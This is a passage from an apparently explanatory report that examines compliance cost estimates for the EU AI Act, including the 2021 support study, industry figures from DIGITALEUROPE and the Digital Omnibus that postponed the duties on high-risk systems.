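The proposal required providers to run a risk management system throughout a product's life. CEPS and its partners had done their calculations before the text existed and did not include the cost of such a system. Pellegrino and colleagues think the CEPS study therefore probably underestimates the cost of the proposal, but they left the item out of their own figures too so that the two sets would be comparable.

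Lawmakers added more obligations before adopting the Act in 2024. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, describes separate obligations for general-purpose models, which other firms can build into many products. These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. The support study's formula cannot account for their cost by adding a few more hours per system, because it is based on a system with one intended use and an average development cost of €170,000. A single general-purpose model can cost far more and serve thousands of products.

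The adopted Act also requires fundamental rights impact assessments for some uses of high-risk systems. The Commission had thought these unnecessary alongside data protection impact assessments. Graux and colleagues find that the same system often needs both, and that the two differ in scope, procedure and supervising authority. The Commission was right to expect an overlap, but because the assessments differ, one cannot simply replace the other. Users must also do this work, and the support study did not estimate their costs.

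Some provisions should reduce costs. The *SME Test* (2025) from Ireland's Department of Enterprise says that small firms will get a simpler form for technical documentation, and that the Commission must regularly assess what certification and compliance cost them. Irish officials made no estimate of their own and, nearly four years after the impact assessment, still relied on its conclusion that most small and medium-sized firms would be unaffected.

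### Later estimates and the Digital Omnibus

The 2021 figures were still in circulation in 2026. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) has Mueller's total in its headline but does not explain it. Bonefeld-Dahl, director general of DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, wrote that a firm with 50 workers and a high-risk product would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

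She cites the 2021 support study for the lower figure and the German AI Association for the higher one. The association's estimate consists of €300,000 in annual operating costs, over €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff, so half of her upper figure for initial costs is a yearly expense. She also cites DIGITALEUROPE's estimate that the Act costs €3.3 billion a year in total. That is about four and a half times the support study's highest figure for 2025, assuming 10% coverage and deducting costs companies would bear anyway. DIGITALEUROPE's estimate may include duties that the study did not cover. If it includes the duties on high-risk systems, it is still largely a forecast, because those duties had not yet taken effect.

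Bonefeld-Dahl reports one real case of a manufacturer abandoning an AI project after looking at the Act's requirements. The company had developed a camera that could tell animals from people, because animals kept triggering the safety barriers at a factory and stopping production at night. This is the kind of indirect cost that Voss wanted the Commission to count, but the account comes from a lobby group and includes neither the company's name nor a cost figure. Outside checks also have an obvious purpose in this case, since a camera that mistook a worker for an animal could leave a dangerous machine running.

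*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), written by researchers working for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, reports that companies struggle most where the Act overlaps with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services, rather than with the Act itself. Small firms often cannot tell which rules apply to them. The German AI Association supported the work, so its backers had no obvious interest in promoting this conclusion. If it is right, estimates of the AI Act's cost alone miss a large part of what companies find difficult.

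The Commission responded to complaints about the burden with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed on 19 November 2025. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), it forecast savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers the whole package, which also changes rules on data and cybersecurity, so subtracting it from any estimate for the AI Act would be a mistake.

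The Council adopted the part on AI on 29 June 2026, as its *Voting result* (2026) records, and it entered into force on 27 July. It eases requirements for certain categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and postpones the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. Companies can already measure what they spend on preparing, but the yearly cost of running a high-risk system under the Act will remain a forecast until the duties apply.
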